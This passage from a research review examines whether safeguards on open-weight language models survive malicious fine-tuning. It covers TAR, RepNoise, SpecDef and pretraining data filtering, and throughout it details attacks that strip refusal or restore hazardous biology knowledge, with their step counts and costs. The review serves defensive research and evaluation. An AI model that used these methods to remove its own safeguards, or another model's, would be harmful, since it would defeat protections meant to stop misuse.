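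TAR's biosecurity safeguard also proved weaker than first reported. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two attacks failed completely and a third restored accuracy to about 45%. Qi and colleagues repeated each attack five times, and the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the accuracy of the undefended model. Small changes to the training settings made attacks succeed more reliably.

Averaging had also made TAR look stronger than it was. The version of the paper that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, though a later version claims only hundreds, and it gave an average over 28 attacks. Most of the 28 were variations on one kind of fine-tuning with the same data. An attacker needs only one attack that works, and the two that used LoRA largely broke the safeguard, but they made up only a fourteenth of the average.

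Qi and colleagues also found that in the attacks TAR did resist, the attacker's gradients became extremely large in the first few steps. The oversized updates probably damaged the model. TAR's protection may therefore depend on the attacker's training becoming unstable, which would explain why modest changes in setup made such a difference.

Neither method seems to have removed the knowledge it targeted. Fine-tuning a RepNoise-treated model on just 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers, and fine-tuning a TAR-treated model on data chosen to preserve its ordinary abilities largely restored its biosecurity accuracy. Unrelated data could not have restored knowledge that was gone. The RepNoise result conflicts with Rosati and colleagues' earlier report that the method could withstand harmless data of this kind. However, earlier researchers had selected those 100 examples because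 they tended to weaken safety, so the material a school uses to train its chatbot would probably do less damage.

TAR reduced utility more than the original tests had shown. The biosecurity model's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on GSM8K and from 54.7% to 21.1% on HumanEval, a test of programming. The model often produced nonsense, even in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Training the whole model removed the need to find a separate set of safety weights, but hazardous and ordinary knowledge still overlapped.

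The biosecurity safeguard also weakened refusal. Before anyone had attacked the model, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 4.3% to 18.8% on one test and from 22.2% to 32.2% on another. Protecting a model against the recovery of hazardous knowledge can therefore make it less likely to refuse other harmful requests.

### How much does resistance slow an attacker down?

A defense that eventually fails may still force an attacker to do much more training. In a 2026 paper on the speed of fine-tuning, Rosati and colleagues counted the steps needed to raise a model's accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions above 60%. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated the attack at several learning rates. The table gives the average number of steps for some of the models.

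| Model | Accuracy before attack | Lowest learning rate | Ten times higher | Thirty times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 48.2% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% accuracy after 510 steps | 30 | 33 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | 44.4% accuracy after 510 steps | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% accuracy after 510 steps | 66 | 66 |

TAR's protection depends on the learning rate, which the attacker chooses. At the lowest rate, 510 steps of fine-tuning barely changed the model's accuracy. At either of the higher rates, the defense failed after about 66 steps, three to seven times as many as the undefended model needed. Some of that difference may reflect the TAR model's lower starting accuracy, although Rosati and colleagues doubt that starting points explain much.

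TAR's simulated attacks don't seem to have helped much here either. GradDiff, a much simpler method that raises the model's loss on hazardous text while keeping it low on other text, lasted about as long as TAR at the higher rates.

These figures measure hazardous knowledge, but Rosati and colleagues report that TAR and RepNoise also failed when the attack targeted refusal. None of the earlier defenses they tested held at every learning rate, though a model trained on filtered data lasted longer than the others.

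### Refusal across many models

Most defense papers use their own attacks and measures of harm, which makes their results hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of which came with a published defense. The attacks ranged from fine-tuning on harmless data to deliberate removal of refusal. For each pair of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 configurations and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge, by more than a tenth.

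Hossain and colleagues graded the harmfulness of replies from 0 to 1, based on whether each reply complied with the request and how specific and convincing it was. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. In a smaller test, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters was no more resistant than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart.

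TAR's refusal model did somewhat better than the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a worst grade of about 0.76 compared with 0.88. But its MMLU-Pro accuracy before any tampering was about 18%, compared with 45% without the defense. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. A less capable model tends to write less convincing harmful answers, so part of TAR's apparent resistance may just be lost ability.

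Hossain and colleagues also tested seven defenses on three models, but did not test RepNoise or SEAM. TAR lowered the average grade after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. RSN-Tune, the neuron-strengthening method that had partly protected refusal during harmless mathematics training, made almost no difference against deliberate attacks.

The defenses worked better against a weakened attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the data was harmful. With settings tuned for each model, a defense called Booster lowered the harm grade from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, every model still had a harm grade of 0.82 or above with the same tuned defenses. These defenses could therefore help a company that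 has overlooked a few harmful examples in its data, but they could not stop someone who collects such examples on purpose.

### Simulating longer attacks

One possible reason for TAR's weakness is that it trains against short attacks, while a real attacker can continue for much longer. Simulating hundreds of steps before every update would be very expensive. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a cheaper method called PATCHER, which runs one long simulated attack, records the total displacement δ, and reuses it for many updates. Its loss is

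α · L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L_safe(θ)

where L_safe is the loss on safe answers. The first term trains the model to stay safe after the attack, and the second keeps it safe before one. The recorded displacement goes out of date as θ changes, but a mathematical analysis in the paper indicates that the resulting error stays small if the developer refreshes δ often enough.

The main tests used attacks that changed all 1.5 billion weights of a Qwen model. With one attack dataset, the attack success rate was 18.2% for PATCHER and 56.0% for plain safety training. With another dataset, the rates were 71.4% and 76.1%, so PATCHER's benefit depended heavily on the attacker's choice of data. TAR did worse than plain safety training in every comparison.

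PATCHER may well improve on TAR, but these results come from its designers, as did the first favorable results for RepNoise and TAR. Other teams should try to break it before anyone relies on it for security.

### What partial resistance is worth

Qi and colleagues cite the fifteen-minute TL-15 rating for safes as an example of a suitably limited claim. A similar rating for a safeguard would state how many training steps, examples and attempts the safeguard withstands, which kinds of change to the weights the rating covers, and how much utility the attacker has to preserve. The kinds of change matter because a safeguard that resists fine-tuning may not resist other modifications. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found this for TAR and SEAM in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*.

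On current evidence, the rating would be modest. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that defense papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers found that the best defenses resist several hundred. In the tests of biosecurity knowledge, TAR would have rated below 100 steps unless the rating covered only very low learning rates.

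The comparison with safes also overstates the protection of open-weight models in some respects. A fifteen-minute delay helps a shop because an alarm may bring the police before the safe opens, but nobody will interrupt an attacker working on a private copy of a model. Someone who removes a model's safeguards can also publish the result, while opening one safe leaves the others closed. The developer therefore has to worry about the most capable person willing to share an unprotected model, not the typical attacker.

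Multiplying the cost of an attack also achieves little when the attack is very cheap. Wang and colleagues note that in 2023, ten harmful examples and less than $0.20 were enough to remove refusal from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Making that attack seven times as expensive would keep the price under $1.40, and a thousandfold increase would keep it under $200. But attacks can also take skill and patience, so a defense that forces people to search for a working configuration may discourage those with little of either, at least until someone publishes such a configuration.

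Partial resistance is more valuable against accidents than against deliberate attacks, since a school that weakens a model's refusals by accident isn't looking for a way around the safeguard. CRL, a defense tested in TamperBench, lowered the average harm grade after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but it made no difference against malicious attacks.

TAR makes the model less capable for every user, including the school, while an attacker may need only a few dozen extra training steps to overcome it. The measured loss of ability is much smaller with RepNoise and SEAM, so a developer could reasonably add one of them to reduce accidents. But if the model could help someone cause critical harm, the developer should assume when deciding whether to release its weights that a determined attacker will remove the safeguard.

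## Is there a provable limit to slowing an attacker down?

Several defenses have failed, but that doesn't show that every defense must. In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues provided stronger evidence by proving a mathematical limit for a broad class of defenses. They studied convergence-rate control, which means making training take more steps to reach (converge on) a solution. They found a way to slow ordinary training almost arbitrarily, then proved that a well-informed attacker can restore the original speed, though this makes the model larger.

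### Curvature and step size

Curvature is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. Where curvature is high, the slope at the start of a step is a poor guide to the slope a short distance away, so a long step can overshoot the lowest point and end at a higher loss on the other side.

Consider a model with two weights, x and y, and the loss

½(Lx² + y²)

The loss is lowest at x = 0, y = 0. Its curvature is L in the x direction and 1 in the y direction. The slopes are Lx and y, so one training step with learning rate η gives

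x ← (1 − ηL)x

y ← (1 − η)y

If η = 1/L, the first step takes x to zero. But each step multiplies y by 1 − 1/L, which is close to 1 when L is large. Cutting the error in y a hundredfold takes n steps, where (1 − 1/L)ⁿ = 1/100. At L = 10, n is about 44, and at L = 1,000 it is about 4,600.

A larger learning rate doesn't solve the problem. With L = 1,000 and the old learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies x by −99, so an error of 0.001 grows to about 970 in three steps. Any rate above 2/L makes x grow. The best fixed rate, 2/(L + 1), only halves the number of steps, to about 2,300.

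Training is slow here because the curvature is uneven. If both directions had a curvature of 1,000, a learning rate of 1/1,000 would bring both errors to zero in one step. The usual measure of unevenness is the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. In this example, the condition number is L.

For more complicated losses, Rosati and colleagues rely on standard results. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to a solution, and let L be an upper bound on the curvature. On any smooth loss, (LD/ε)² steps of gradient descent are enough to bring the slope below ε. On a bowl-shaped loss, the best method that uses only gradients can bring the loss within ε of its minimum in about √(2LD²/ε) steps. Multiplying L by 100 multiplies the first step count by 10,000 and the second by 10. Both are worst-case figures, so they don't prove that a particular attack will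 take that long.

*Taming Curvature* (2026) adds experimental evidence from transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. It describes a technique that holds curvature down early in training. Transformers trained this way stayed stable over a much wider range of learning rates than ordinary ones, whose curvature rose rapidly under the same settings.

### Raising curvature on purpose

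A developer could also try to increase D, or to trap the attacker's training in a bad local minimum, a point where the loss is high but every small move makes it higher. Rosati and colleagues consider neither promising, which leaves curvature as the remaining option. A pretrained model is already close to good solutions for new tasks, and bad local minima seem to be rare in deep networks and very hard to find.

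Their method, SpecDef (short for Spectral Deformation), changes the model once before release to raise the curvature of its loss while leaving its outputs the same. A toy model that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, shows how this is possible. The model returns its input unchanged if a = b = 1, and also if a = 100 and b = 0.01, but in the second version a small change to b has 100 times as much effect on the output. If the loss is half the squared error on an input of 1, the curvature in the b direction is a², which rises from 1 to 10,000. The two versions are equally useful to someone who only runs the model, but the second is much harder to train.

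For deep networks, Rosati and colleagues proved a lower bound on the largest curvature. The bound depends on the largest singular value of a weight matrix, which is the size of the strongest component that SVD finds. It can be very loose when the components of neighboring matrices point in different directions. In a small test network, though, raising the largest singular value from 1 to 1,000 raised the average curvature from about 1.5 to 580.

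The main tests used full-sized language models. A multiplier sets the strength of SpecDef. The table shows the results, averaged over three runs, of Rosati and colleagues fine-tuning an eight-billion-weight Llama model on harmful questions and answers. They stopped a run when a classifier judged more than 60% of the replies harmful, or when the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) doubled. They count the second outcome, a broken model, as a successful defense.

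| Learning rate | No SpecDef | Multiplier 10,000 | Multiplier 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 293 steps, 62% harmful | 13 steps, 62% harmful, some runs broke the model | 10 steps, 4% harmful, all runs broke it |
| Ten times higher | 63 steps, 65% harmful | 10 steps, 27% harmful, some runs broke the model | 10 steps, 3% harmful, all runs broke it |
| Thirty times higher | 40 steps, 75% harmful | 10 steps, 16% harmful, all runs broke the model | 10 steps, 3% harmful, all runs broke it |

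With a multiplier of a million, every run broke the model by the first check, at step 10. The results at 10,000 are harder to interpret, partly because the classifier sometimes mistakes garbled text for harmful text. Hazardous knowledge was easier to protect than refusal, and at a multiplier of 2,500, every attempt to restore biosecurity knowledge broke the model. A multiplier that is too low can speed up training, so a developer would have to test it before relying on it.

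In theory, an attacker could avoid breaking the model by using a much lower learning rate. SpecDef is meant to make the required rate so low that the updates have no numerical effect. Rosati and colleagues put the lowest effective rate at about one in a million for many language models, after finding that an undefended model did not learn the biosecurity task within 510 steps at lower rates. A longer attack might work at a lower rate, and the same paper puts the limit ten times lower for a smaller model.

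SpecDef also resisted attacks that used three optimizers designed to handle uneven curvature, although it needed a multiplier of 100,000 against one of them. On GPT-OSS-20B, which has about 20 billion weights, a multiplier of 10,000 stopped every attack that used LoRA, but 1,000 did not.

SpecDef places little burden on the developer. Even at a multiplier of one billion, it changed no reported benchmark score by more than a percentage point, whereas TAR had badly damaged the model's mathematics and programming. Treating ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B took less than 15 seconds. Treating every layer can double the model's size, but treating a few was often enough.

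SpecDef's main drawback is that it obstructs training on any data, including training by legitimate users. The school's company could run the protected model but could not teach it algebra. In *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues describe an early version as a lock on all further training and compare it with digital rights management, the technical locks on films and music that anti-circumvention law makes it illegal to break. The comparison fits because people do break those locks, which is partly why the law exists.

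### What an informed attacker needs

Rosati and colleagues derive the limit from two theorems. The first is that a defense of this kind can raise the largest curvature without limit, while preserving the model's outputs, only by changing the weight matrices. The theorem applies to networks in which weight matrices alternate with activation functions, the simple nonlinear operations between layers. The inputs must have a bounded size, and the activation functions and their first two derivatives must not greatly magnify differences between inputs. They extend the result to transformers and other common designs under further technical assumptions.

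The second theorem gives the cost of undoing such a change. Let M be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in the protected model. For any whole number k, an attacker can reduce M to

M^(1/k)

with a model about k times as large. If M is a million, doubling the model's size reduces it to 1,000, tripling the size reduces it to 100, and a sixfold increase reduces it to 10.

This favors the attacker, whose work grows only with the logarithm of M. The developer would have to raise M from a million to a billion to force a ninefold increase in size instead of a sixfold one. In a test on a single protected layer of a Llama model, raising the multiplier from 100,000 to a billion increased the k the attacker needed only from 2 to 4.

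The attack took more resources when Rosati and colleagues protected every layer of SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights. Restoring normal training required about four times as many weights at a multiplier of 100,000, six times as many at a million and ten times as many at ten million. The number of weights therefore rose faster than the logarithm of the multiplier, and the researchers attribute this to moderately large singular values in many layers multiplying together. Still, for one of these attacks the memory required rose only from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card. The time per step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, so 100 steps would take about twelve minutes.

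The same multiple is a bigger obstacle for a bigger model. Someone who can rent data-center hardware could train a model six times the size of one with eight billion weights, but few organizations could train a model six times the size of one with a trillion. Smaller models are also inexpensive to fine-tune. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Six times that would be at most a few hundred dollars.

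The theorem also sets only an upper bound on the effort an attacker needs, so an easier attack may exist. Rosati and colleagues think this unlikely for the class of defenses as a whole, but they acknowledge that SpecDef itself is not secure against an attacker who recognizes it. They didn't try to disguise the change SpecDef makes, since the general attack would work even if they had.

The limit does not depend on entanglement. The proofs involve the matrices, the inputs and the activation functions, but not which weights serve refusal and which serve utility. If refusal occupied a block of weights that nothing else used, an attacker could restore normal training speed just as easily. The limit exists because the attacker holds the weights and can rewrite any matrix the developer has altered.

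### Outside the theorem

Rosati and colleagues say they have proved that controlling the convergence rate cannot provide security. This claim is somewhat stronger than their two theorems support, because the theorems cover only defenses that raise curvature. The case against increasing the distance to a solution, or trapping training in a bad minimum, relies on earlier experiments and on results about typical networks.

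The theorems don't directly explain why the earlier defenses failed either. RepNoise, TAR and the others left the model's singular values almost unchanged, so they weren't slowing training by raising curvature. Rosati and colleagues suspect that these defenses instead make the loss unusually flat for harmful data, so each training step makes little progress. They designed an attack based on this diagnosis and tried it on seven defenses that had each resisted 510 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. Six failed after an average of 23 to 196 steps, depending on the defense, and TAR partly resisted.

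The theorem doesn't cover defenses that work by means other than slowing training. Rosati and colleagues suggest looking at hardware attestation, in which a chip proves what software it is running, and functional encryption, which lets someone compute a particular result from encrypted data without seeing the rest. Both would restrict what an attacker can do with the model file. Another approach is to remove hazardous information, but *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that this alone cannot guarantee slow recovery. The theorem also doesn't cover attacks that leave the weights unchanged, such as prompts that get around refusal.

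The attacker in the theorem has to know what the developer did and how to counter it. Someone who follows an ordinary fine-tuning tutorial would ruin a model protected by SpecDef, and might well give up. Rosati and colleagues expect the method to deter attackers with little skill or money, but not a state that wants to develop weapons.

The theorem also doesn't cover accidental damage, which involves no attacker. SpecDef would keep the school from weakening refusal by accident, but only by stopping it from fine-tuning the model at all. A more useful defense would raise curvature for harmful data and leave it low for everything else. In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) try to do this by training a model to have a high condition number on a harmful task while keeping it usable for other tasks. Their theory covers linear models, though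 the method also worked on deeper networks.

Entanglement also matters for this kind of selective defense. In a linear model with squared error, the curvature depends only on the input features, so two tasks can have different curvature in the same model if their data use different features. If harmful and harmless data use the same features, a developer can't make the harmful task hard to learn without making the harmless task hard to learn too.

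## Is removing hazardous knowledge more durable than guarding refusal?

Protecting refusal leaves a model's hazardous knowledge in place. If attackers can remove refusal from any model whose weights they have, the harm they can do with it depends on the hazardous knowledge it still contains, so a developer might do better to focus on removing that knowledge.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured refusal and knowledge separately in Llama-3 models with between 1 and 405 billion weights. They estimated a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying two figures:

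accuracy on WMDP × share of dangerous requests answered

The original models typically answered fewer than 5% of requests about biological weapons. After the researchers removed refusal, the share rose to as much as 95%. Accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions, which ranged from about 55% in the smallest model to 85% in the largest, hardly changed.

A model with 85% accuracy would go from about 0.04 to 0.81 on this measure if its compliance rose from 5% to 95%. A model with 25% accuracy, the level achieved by guessing, would reach only 0.24 after the same loss of refusal. The measure is rough, because WMDP's questions are harmless and a good score doesn't prove that a model could help anyone build a weapon. Still, it shows why the loss of refusal matters more in a larger model, which contains more hazardous knowledge.

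### Three ways to remove knowledge

*Data filtering* removes text on hazardous topics before training, so the model never learns them. *Unlearning* trains a finished model to lose its knowledge of these topics. *Localization* lets the model learn them but confines the knowledge to a chosen set of weights, which the developer deletes before release.

RMU, a common unlearning method, pushes the model's internal state toward a random vector for text on the unwanted topic and holds it close to its original value for other text. Circuit Breaker pushes the state for unwanted text until it is perpendicular to the original. RepNoise and the hazardous-knowledge version of TAR have similar aims. All four methods have to undo something the model has already learned, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in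 pretraining.

Localization grew out of gradient routing, which Cloud and other researchers proposed in 2024. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They divide the weights into a small set θ_forget and a large set θ_retain, and treat each piece of training text according to its label:

- Text labeled as belonging to the unwanted topic updates only θ_forget. The training program sets the gradient for θ_retain to zero.
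- For some of the text labeled harmless, the program sets θ_forget to zero while the model makes its predictions, so that θ_retain learns to work alone.
- Unlabeled text updates everything.

After training, the developer sets θ_forget to zero permanently.

The method's main advantage is that it tolerates labeling mistakes. If a filter misses a document, the model trains on it like any other, but with masking, unlabeled text on the unwanted topic still tends to update θ_forget, because those weights already handle the topic. Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens (words or parts of words), unlabeled. The finished model predicted Spanish about as well as one trained normally on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many.

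In a more realistic test, they removed biology knowledge from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned it on biology until it predicted biology text as well as a model with that knowledge intact. This took 50 steps after RMU, 325 after filtering out the biology articles, and 350 after masking. Masking also made training about 5% less efficient. These models are tiny by current standards, and predicting biology text well is only a proxy for dangerous capability.

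*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method for mixture-of-experts models, which process each token with only a few of their many subnetworks. The method moves hazardous knowledge into particular subnetworks that the developer can remove.

Separability helps an attacker delete refusal while keeping the model's other abilities, but it also lets the developer delete hazardous knowledge and keep the rest before an attacker has access to the model. Masking also creates a separate region for that knowledge during training, so the developer doesn't have to look for one in the finished model.

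### The Deep Ignorance experiment

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the largest open test of filtering for tamper resistance. The researchers trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens came from a richer mixture that included many scientific papers. The models differed in which documents the researchers had removed from the training data.

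The full filter has two stages. The first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining documents, pass immediately. The rest go to a small trained classifier, which checks whether each one concerns the hazardous topics. Applying both stages throughout added less than 1% to the training computation.

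The main tests used two versions of the filter. The "strong" version skips the classifier and removes every document that the term list flags, which was 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in the final mixture. The "weak" version does the same in pretraining but uses the classifier on the final mixture, where it removed 4.96%. O'Brien and colleagues made up for the removed text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

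A model can beat random guessing on WMDP without knowing the material. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 of the 1,273 biosecurity questions because three other models could answer them without seeing the question. They also used a harder format in which the model scores each answer separately and can't compare the options. Guessing would score 25% in that format too.

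| Model | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, harder format | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

In the harder format, the filtered models scored at or barely above chance. Filtering did little harm to general ability, though the strong filter may have slightly lowered scores on MMLU, which includes some biology.

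O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the hazardous topics. The filtered models resisted this better than any model protected only after training, by a factor of more than ten in the researchers' estimate. The longest such attack in the earlier studies the researchers compared lasted 3,000 steps and used far fewer examples.

Filtering also withstood fine-tuning that wasn't intended to undo it. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. A school that fine-tunes a filtered model on algebra can't accidentally restore knowledge the model never had.

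O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on papers that another model had rewritten with wrong facts, expecting this to slow an attacker down. The false papers made little difference to most attacks and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary, and so better at guessing.

### What the attack costs

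The four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours in total on two Nvidia H200 processors, or 34 processor-hours. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a single run that trains all the weights takes close to 10 processor-hours. At $5 per processor-hour, one such attack would cost about $50.

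They treat this as roughly the price of reversing the safeguard, while O'Brien and colleagues describe the same 10,000 steps as an attack that their models resisted. The attack used only about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. Removing refusal can cost far less than fifty dollars, but even a fifty-dollar cost would not stop a motivated attacker.

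An attacker may find the training text harder to obtain than the computing time. The $50 estimate assumes the attacker already has a suitable dataset. O'Brien and colleagues used one that experts had assembled as part of WMDP, a project that cost more than $200,000 including its test questions. They think collecting good material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, and that dangerous material would be harder to obtain than the mild stand-in they used. Nobody has measured how much poor data weakens an attack, so this barrier is plausible but its size is unknown.

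Filtering seems to give weak protection when the removed data is readily available. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein sequence models with up to 3 billion weights on data that excluded viral proteins. Filtering made the largest model clearly worse at predicting viral proteins and the effects of mutations in them. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored both abilities almost entirely, for at most about $80 of computing time. Maiwald and colleagues call filtering moderately effective but not durable against an attacker with modest resources and access to relevant data.

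### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

A model can use information in its prompt that it didn't learn in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, each based on a paper's abstract, and tested models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Someone could supply the missing text in the same way by connecting such a model to a search tool.

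Circuit breaking did better on this test because it disrupts how the model processes text on the topic, wherever the text comes from. O'Brien and colleagues found that models with both methods resisted a wider range of attacks than models with either one. But no defense they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with hazardous text in the prompt.

This failure matters less if the text is easy to find, because someone who can retrieve the right paper can read it, and the model may add little. The model adds more if the reader couldn't understand the paper alone or if the task requires combining many papers. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends using filtering alongside other defenses, though it describes filtering as one of the most durable.

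### Does missing information guarantee slow recovery?

The case for filtering rests on the intuition that an attacker can quickly uncover knowledge hidden in a model but must slowly teach it knowledge it lacks. In their October 2026 paper on information removal, Rosati and colleagues asked whether the absence of information is enough to guarantee that an attacker will need some minimum number of training updates.

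Information here means mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent. For filtering, the two things are the excluded dataset and the model's weights, and for unlearning, they are the correct answers and the model's internal state.

Zero information turns out to be compatible with almost instant recovery. Suppose the input x is either +1 or −1, the correct answer is x itself, and the model has a single weight a and outputs ax. The developer releases it with a = 0. The output is then always 0, so it reveals nothing about the answer. The attacker's loss is

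½(a − 1)²

The slope at a = 0 is −1, so one step with a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1, which makes the model perfect. Before that step, the model lacked the answer but already had an input from which the answer was trivial to learn.

The second part of the argument is that an attacker can use the idea behind SpecDef in reverse, rewriting a model's weights to make training faster without changing the model's outputs. This rewriting adds no information, so a guarantee that depends only on information would have to hold for every such version of the model, including the one that trains fastest.

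Rosati and colleagues tried this on the Deep Ignorance models, rewriting some of the weights in a single pass without data or training. They then fine-tuned each model for 293 updates on 1,172 WMDP questions and kept 100 others for testing. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Updates to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
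| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to train slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Strong filter | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Strong filter, rewritten to train quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rewriting erased the filtered model's advantage on the training questions. The researchers could also make the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one without removing anything from its training data. At the start of the paper, they conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured was an artifact of how the weights represent the model.

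That claim is stronger than these results support. On the held-out questions, which are a better test of knowledge than the ones used in training, rewriting closed about three fifths of the gap. The remaining six points are six questions out of 100, so they could be chance, but the experiment doesn't show that the gap vanished. The experiment also compares a filtered model that the researchers had sped up with an unfiltered one they had not. If the same method speeds up both, the filtered model might still be slower.

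The two studies also used very different attacks. The October attack trained on exam questions, with 293 updates of four questions each. O'Brien and colleagues trained on papers, with 10,000 updates of 16 long passages each, or about 137 times as many examples. Exam questions can teach test-taking as well as biology, and Rosati and colleagues kept items that other models could answer without seeing the question. The ordinary filtered model's score of 45.3% is about what it would get by always choosing the longest answer.

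O'Brien and colleagues showed that a long, conventional attack makes slow progress against a filtered model. The October paper by Rosati and colleagues proves that missing information alone can't guarantee slow progress, and its experiment gives good reason to think that a change to the weights that takes little compute makes recovery faster. Neither study shows how a model changed in this way would respond to 10,000 steps of training on papers, which is the test a developer would most like to see. Rosati and colleagues later claim only that their result limits what filtering can certify, not whether filtering is useful.

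They also found that a small language model tended to relearn a task faster if its original training on that task had come near the end, even when the amount of that training was the same. The unfiltered Deep Ignorance model finished its training on a mixture rich in scientific papers, so part of its head start may come from the timing of that material.

### Can filtering be made stronger?

The benefit of filtering training data depends heavily on how it is done. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion weights while keeping knowledge of biology. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases. A document about farming might mention a disease in one sentence, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole document.

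Removing tokens worked much better than removing whole documents. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. To catch up with the unfiltered model, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much medical text as an RMU model, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. This 1.5-fold advantage is far smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found over circuit breaking. The studies differ in model size, subject and unlearning method, so a developer shouldn't assume that every filter brings a tenfold gain.

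Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, pretrained models on filtered data and regularly added training steps that made them worse at predicting medical text. A one-billion-weight model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to reach an unfiltered model's performance as one trained only on filtered data. This method worked where training on false biology papers had failed in *Deep Ignorance*, perhaps because it directly raises the loss on real text instead of teaching an alternative.

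A twentyfold increase would turn a $50 attack into a $1,000 one, which is still cheap. The increase in data could matter more, because an attacker might struggle to find about 6 billion tokens of relevant text, up from 305 million, although repeated passes over a smaller set could be enough. The October result is a good reason to repeat the comparison on rewritten models, since some of the extra resistance may come from how the suppressed model represents the hazardous knowledge.

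How these methods behave in much larger models is unclear. Rathi and Radford found that filtering removed more ability from larger models, but that larger models also needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to recover it. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for recovery in protein models. Rathi and Radford also warn that a capable enough model might learn a hazardous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

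### Where entanglement comes back

With filtering, a developer doesn't have to find hazardous knowledge in the weights but still has to find it in the training data, where it also overlaps with ordinary knowledge. The term list in Deep Ignorance includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "hematopoiesis", the formation of blood cells. On a mixed set of test documents, the list caught 98% of those about hazardous topics, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about those topics. The rest were mostly ordinary science that a strong filter would remove.

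Removing hazardous knowledge harms related knowledge more in some subjects than in others. In the protein models, removing viral proteins had almost no effect on predictions about other proteins. Medicine and biology overlap more. Rathi and Radford's token filter slightly lowered scores on biology questions but not on other subjects. Document filtering harmed biology knowledge more for the same loss of medical knowledge.

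In the Wikipedia experiment, removing only biology articles made the model somewhat worse at medicine, chemistry and earth science. A stricter filter that also removed those subjects made it much worse at them, but raised the number of steps needed to relearn biology only from 325 to 350. At least in that small model, removing the neighboring subjects added very little protection. Masking kept more of the neighboring knowledge than the strict filter and was just as hard to undo.

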